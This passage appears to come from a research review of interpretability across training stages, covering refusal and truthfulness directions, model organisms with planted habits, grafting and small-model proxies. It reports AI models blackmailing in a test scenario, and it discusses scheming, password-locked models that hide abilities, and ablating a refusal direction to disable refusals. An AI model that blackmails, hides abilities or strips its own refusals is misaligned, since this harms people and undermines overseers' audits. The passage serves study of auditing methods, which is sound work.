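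The overlap is low partly because the tokens were chosen where the activations had diverged. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning mostly keeps the base model's directions but changes when they are active. Stecher and colleagues saw nearly the reverse between step 1,000 and the end of pretraining, when features kept their meaning but changed direction. A direction found in the base model may therefore still be usable in a chat model, but the description of what activates it may be out of date.

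### Features that seem to be new

Other researchers have looked for features that exist only after fine-tuning by training a crosscoder on a base and a chat model and selecting features whose direction has zero length in the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these features already exist in the base model. The penalty on long directions can shrink a feature's direction to zero in the base model merely because the feature is weaker there. A crosscoder can also represent the same information in the base model with a different combination of features.

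To detect both errors, they took each chat-only feature, with activity f(x) and chat direction d, and found the multiple β that best explained a target vector y(x) from each model:

minimise Σ ‖β f(x) d − y(x)‖²

They did this once with the crosscoder's reconstructions as targets and once with its errors. A feature really is specific to the chat model if its β for the base model is close to zero compared with its β for the chat model. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features of a standard crosscoder failed this test. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active features in each batch, with no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem. So the number of new features depends on the type of crosscoder, as the number of disappearing features did for pretraining checkpoints.

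The features that passed had clear meanings, such as requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. They also had a causal effect on the chat model's predictions. Minder and colleagues took 3,176 features from the improved crosscoder, added the more chat-specific half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of the response, this removed half of the difference from the chat model's normal predictions. Adding the other half of the features instead removed 6 percent.

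Much of the difference was at the tokens that mark the start and end of a user's or model's turn. Using the chat model's activations at only those tokens worked at least as well as adding the more specific half of the features. Someone who studies a base model only on ordinary text would never see these tokens.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Galichin and colleagues' results make it more likely, for at least some of the features, that they are old ones responding to different inputs. These include features involved in refusing harmful requests.

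### Truthfulness carries over better than refusal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared four kinds of finding in base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with some additional models.

A test of factual knowledge replaced the residual stream at one layer and token of a false statement with that from a true one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The layers and positions that mattered were almost the same before and after fine-tuning, with correlations of about 0.98 or more. However, these correlations were calculated after setting the lower half of the values to zero, which hides smaller differences, and individual values still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test identifies places in the residual stream, but not the heads or neurons that write to it.

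Du and colleagues found that activations from the base model almost always worked when patched into the fine-tuned model, but activations from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. Prakash and colleagues, however, found that activations from fine-tuned models did work in the base model. The results may differ because Prakash and colleagues studied narrower fine-tuning, or because they patched the outputs of a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream.

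A model's truthfulness direction is its average activation for true statements minus its average activation for false ones. The base model's direction classified statements in the chat model about as well as the chat model's own, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points across six datasets. Adding or subtracting either direction also changed the chat model's answers about equally well. This is consistent with Duan's finding that most probes lose little accuracy after brief fine-tuning.

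They found a refusal direction the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they removed the direction to prevent refusals of harmful requests and added it to cause refusals of harmless ones.

| Model the direction came from | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model | 1% | 100% |
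| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction hardly works in the chat model, but adding it to the model with only supervised fine-tuning made that model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests. The base model refuses only 21 percent of harmful requests, so its direction may reflect the difference between harmful and harmless text more than it reflects refusal.

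Galichin and colleagues' study of Gemma 2 2B helps explain why the transfer fails. They chose 64 features from the base model's SAE that responded more to harmful than to harmless requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing this approximation reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 percent. When they instead chose features by their activity in the base model, the share fell only to about 70 percent, and the two sets had only five features in common. The useful directions were already in the base model's SAE, but identifying them required observing the chat model.

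The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it captures only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest could include directions that fine-tuning created.

In their last comparison, Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last layer that adjust how confident a model is while hardly affecting which token ranks first. Fine-tuned models often differ from base models in confidence, but their entropy neurons were largely the same. The base-model finding therefore survives fine-tuning, but something else must account for much of the difference in confidence.

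### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

All the fine-tuned models in the last few sections learned at least partly from example responses. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared this kind of training with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics and coding problems. They started from four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so their results concern further training of a chat model, not the step from base model to chat model. They measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and agreement with the user's opinions.

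| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in behaviour | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Results classed as shifted | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Peak learning rate, mathematics / coding | 0.00002 / 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| Steps, mathematics / coding | 351 / 420 | 150 / 200 |

Reinforcement learning changed the models much less than supervised fine-tuning did, but it also used a learning rate two to four times lower and fewer than half as many steps. It included a small penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacked. Adding a strong version of this penalty to supervised fine-tuning roughly halved the drift in two of the models, from 4.68 to 2.29 points. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning itself. Each combination of model, method and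 task was also run only once.

For seven of the behaviours, Elcock and colleagues measured how far apart the activations for opposite examples were:

ratio = distance between the two averages after training ÷ distance before training

Supervised fine-tuning reduced this ratio for several concepts, including refusal, while reinforcement learning left it close to 1. Changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behaviour (absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.95). But the ratio measures only distance and would stay at 1 if training rotated the direction by 90 degrees, so it does not show whether an old probe would still work. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, a frozen probe did lose accuracy during reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

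The checkpoints also show that some behaviours, such as agreeing with the user, changed early in supervised fine-tuning and partly recovered later, while the activations kept moving away from those of the original model throughout. A behavioural test alone would therefore not show that an old analysis is safe to reuse.

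## Cheaply made test models in place of fully trained ones

To test whether an interpretability method works, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. They therefore train models, called model organisms, to show a chosen unwanted behaviour, such as stating false facts or giving harmful advice. A model organism usually acquires the behaviour in a short fine-tuning run on data about little else, whereas a model in everyday use would acquire it during its full training, mixed in with everything else it learns.

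*Narrow Finetuning Is Different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) gives three reasons why this matters. Narrow data leaves most of the model's behaviour unconstrained, so odd behaviour can appear elsewhere. The data's topic may come up where it doesn't belong. What the model learns may also be more fragile. A researcher who replied to the post had tested for this fragility in a toy version of password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The hiding was more fragile in fine-tuned models than in ones trained from scratch. The researcher guessed that the published experiments, which used fine-tuning, had therefore underestimated the number of training examples needed to undo the hiding by a factor of 2 to 10.

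Cloud and Slocum also partly defend model organisms. They argue that companies fine-tune on fairly narrow data too, and that a model that schemes against its developers might also show traces of that scheming in unrelated contexts.

### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

Slocum had noticed that models with implanted false facts brought them up in conversations that were only loosely related. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, investigated this systematically. They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

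δⱼ = average of [h(fine-tuned model, j) − h(original model, j)]

They then read these vectors in three ways:

- The logit lens scores tokens by passing δ through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's last hidden state.
- Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δ while the model processes a prompt in which several tokens are each followed by a copy of themselves. The model then tends to predict a token that δ represents.
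- Steering adds a multiple of δ to the activations at every position while the model answers unrelated requests. The researchers used the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent.

One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only number sequences. Its Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model as it wrote a joke about a barista, its output included a "cozy cat coffee".

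They tested 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters and gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. The agent could ask the models up to five questions, and it identified the broad aim for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent without the activation results identified it for only 39 percent with 50 questions.

Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace. Traces of narrow fine-tuning remained readable even among the changes from chat tuning. When Minder and colleagues compared some of the organisms with the base model, so that the difference included both kinds of training, the agent did about as well as before. A method that succeeds on organisms by detecting traces of narrow fine-tuning might therefore find nothing in a model that acquired the same behaviour during broad training.

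### Why the traces form, and how to reduce them

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards cakes. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues undid the fine-tuning along δ alone:

P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

h(new) = P h(original) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned)

Here P keeps the part of a vector that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. The replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. On ordinary text it lowered the loss in two of them, so the shift had been raising it there. In the third, a Gemma model, the replacement raised the loss on ordinary text slightly, but so did replacing unrelated directions.

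They tried to fix this by mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. One web text for every ten fine-tuning documents already weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. But mixing can also weaken the behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at the lowest ratio, and fine-tuning also instilled the false facts less strongly. A model organism trained on mixed data may therefore be harder to interpret partly because it has learned less of the intended behaviour.

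### Sixty-one organisms with three habits

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by comparing organisms that show a behaviour about equally often. They built 61 models from OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with one of three harmless habits: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the topic is military. The most realistic of their seven training methods repeats the preference-tuning stage of the model's original training, with some of the data changed to favour the habit. The other six add the habit afterwards, through preference tuning, example conversations or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

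The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the versions of each habit were similarly strong. They then compared each organism's activations with those of the model before this training, using steering, the logit lens and two newer tools, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers change the representation.

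The table shows logit lens results for the submarine habit in OLMo. The last column is the total probability the lens assigns to relevant words among its top 100 tokens in the last layer.

| Training method | How often the model shows the habit | Probability of relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated into the original preference tuning | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Later preference tuning, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
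| Later preference tuning, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Example conversations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Example conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The habit is almost equally strong in all five models, but its trace is 20 times as strong in the last as in the first. For the other habits and in Gemma, the integrated version was also among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. The logit lens gave a different result for Italian food, though many of its readings were no stronger than noise.

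The rankings of training methods were also inconsistent. They were similar in OLMo and Gemma for Italian food but differed substantially for the cake facts. Generating the submarine data differently made the habit harder to read and changed the ranking again. Chance does not seem to explain these differences, because retraining OLMo's cake models with the data in two other orders changed the results little. However, the cake facts are hard to read in most versions, so those results had less room to vary.

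Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help either. In eight comparisons that used activation oracles on OLMo models, it made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing clearly made habits harder to find, perhaps partly because they did not hold the strength of the habit constant. The two studies also used different tools and, for some of the models, different kinds of unrelated data.

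Distillation had a larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 further models, called students, on the answers of either an organism from the other family or a model that had only been prompted to show the habit. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3 percent of attempts for students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1 percent for the organisms themselves. The rate was lowest for students of preference-tuned organisms, at 5.6 percent. The researchers suggest that students learn the habit only from their teacher's normal answers and so don't pick up the unnatural style of the original fine-tuning data.

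All these results depend on having the model from before the habit was added, which an auditor of a real model may not have. Without it, the logit lens and activation oracles generally did worse. The most realistic method also changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect habits acquired earlier to be even harder to find, but have not tested this. If they are right, success rates on these test models overstate how well the same tools would work on a fully trained model.

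### Damage can hide a behaviour

Although narrow training data can make a model organism's behaviour unrealistically easy to read, hasty fine-tuning can have the opposite effect by damaging the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the OLMo organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61).

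The relation varies. Among 163 medical models with planted biases about patients, the Jacobian lens revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (0.49), but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40).

Wang and colleagues recommend preference tuning over supervised fine-tuning, followed by moving the weights W part of the way back to the original:

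W(new) = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(organism)

In one of the medical models, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before and made the model more like the original. The paper advises against mixing in chat data unless there is a specific reason. The medical models had almost no readable traces to remove, and mixing made their written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. So it makes sense to measure the traces before diluting them.

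### Moving a belief from one checkpoint to another

A more faithful organism would learn from the synthetic documents before instruction tuning, but then each new set of documents would require repeating all the later training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a shortcut called grafting. They train the base model on the documents, calculate how its weights changed, and add this change to the finished chat model:

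Δ = θ(base model after the documents) − θ(base model)

θ(graft) = θ(chat model) + αΔ

The strength α is normally 1, so the result equals the base model plus the change from the documents plus the change from the original chat training. Grafting therefore assumes that each change would have been much the same if the two had been made in sequence.

Grafts avoided much of the damage caused by training the chat model directly. After direct training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 percent chance of being real, compared with 18 percent for the graft and 3 percent for the original model. Probes fitted on the original Qwen model to separate real from fictional things also worked better on the grafts than on the directly trained models, with an average AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.65, compared with 0.84 on the original. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes worked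 about equally well on grafts and directly trained models.

The grafts often showed the intended behaviour less strongly, which could explain why they did less damage. To check, the researchers stopped direct training once the model believed a set of false facts about as firmly as the graft did. The graft still kept more of its preferences. The researchers measured preferences by decisiveness, the average of |2p − 1| over pairs of options, where p is the estimated probability that the model prefers the first option. On a scale from 0 to 100, the original model scored 65, the graft 60 and the directly trained model 33.

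### How closely a graft matches the real intervention

Nutter and colleagues also used the more expensive training process for one behaviour, concern for animal welfare. They trained Qwen3-14B's base model on the documents mixed with web text, then on 200,000 instruction examples. The control model had web text in place of the documents.

| | Control | Documents before instruction tuning | Documents after it | Graft |
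|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the behaviour (0–100) | 29 | 46 | 66 | 72 |
| School mathematics | 82% | 92% | 3% | 65% |
| Decisiveness (0–100) | 18 | 16 | 11 | 14 |

The graft is closer than direct training to the real intervention in mathematics and decisiveness, but not in the strength of the behaviour, which it overshoots by 26 points, compared with 20 for direct training. It also gives invented names too high a chance of being real, 50 percent on average. The average is 61 percent after direct training, while the real intervention raises it by only 5 points over the control.

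The overshoot can be much larger. Nutter and colleagues studied a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents describing good values before instruction tuning. Immediately after training on the documents, the model blackmailed in none of the runs of a test scenario, compared with 19 percent for the control. Later training undid most of this benefit, and after reinforcement learning the rates were 32.5 percent for the model and 45 percent for the control. The graft's rate was only 0.2 percent because its change was added after the training that eroded the effect. Someone using the graft to predict the finished model's behavior would have got the direction right but greatly overestimated the benefit.

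The change itself carries over well between checkpoints. A change trained once on OLMo-3-32B, before instruction tuning, was added to several later checkpoints, including ones after reinforcement learning. It kept the models' preferences intact at all of them, whereas changes learned after instruction tuning made the models less decisive.

Grafting worked less well for conversations. Fine-tuning a chat model directly on bad medical advice made it give misaligned answers to 15 percent of unrelated questions. The graft did so for 0.13 percent at normal strength and needed three times that strength to reach a similar rate. Someone who tested only at normal strength could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the base model had not learned the tendency.

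### Small models as predictors of data effects

Small models are much more dependable for predicting how a choice of training data will affect a larger model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and measured their losses on six tests. The losses of the 57-million-parameter models correlated closely with those of the 760-million-parameter ones, which used 175 times as much compute. When the difference in compute was 370 times, the correlation was clearly weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but stayed high on the other four.

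The prediction can work even when the small model's accuracy is no better than guessing, as it was on two tests of common sense. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.10 and each of the others 0.30. If better data raises the right answer to 0.22 and lowers the others to 0.26, the model still chooses a wrong answer. But its loss falls from 2.30 to 1.51, and researchers can use this improvement to predict how the same data will affect a larger model.

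For such a prediction to work, only a simple relation has to hold across datasets D:

loss of large model(D) ≈ a + b · loss of small model(D)

The constants a and b account for the small model's worse performance. The two models don't have to match internally, and can use different heads and features to learn from the same text. A claim about a particular head or direction has no such constants to correct for a mismatch, so it is wrong if the larger model does the same job with a different part. The loss is also an average over many examples, which hides differences on individual ones. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the correlation was weaker for many individual SQuAD questions.

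Small models and model organisms also stand in for fully trained models in different ways. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes a proxy model, trained by the original recipe with less compute, from a proxy treatment, such as fine-tuning in place of pretraining. Khaddaj and colleagues used proxy models, changing only the size of the model and the amount of training. Most model organisms use a proxy treatment, which replaces the training that would produce the behaviour.

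Small models still have limits as predictors. In *Olmix* (2026), models with 30 million parameters ranked mixtures of training data much as 1-billion-parameter models did, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, but for 1-million-parameter models it was only 0.73. Training settings matter too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. They explain this with the effect of a single training step on the validation loss:

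change in loss ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η² / 2) gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g and g_val are the gradients on the training and validation data, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures whether the training data moves the weights in a direction that lowers the validation loss. The second term grows with the square of η, so it can outweigh the first when η is large. Training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual raised their rank correlation with carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95 across 23 datasets.

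A benchmark made of model organisms also only has to rank interpretability tools correctly. But how easily a behaviour can be read from a model depends on the combination of tool, training method and model family, so a tool that does well on one organism can do badly on the next. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on organisms made in several ways, including distillation, with the behaviour equally strong in each.
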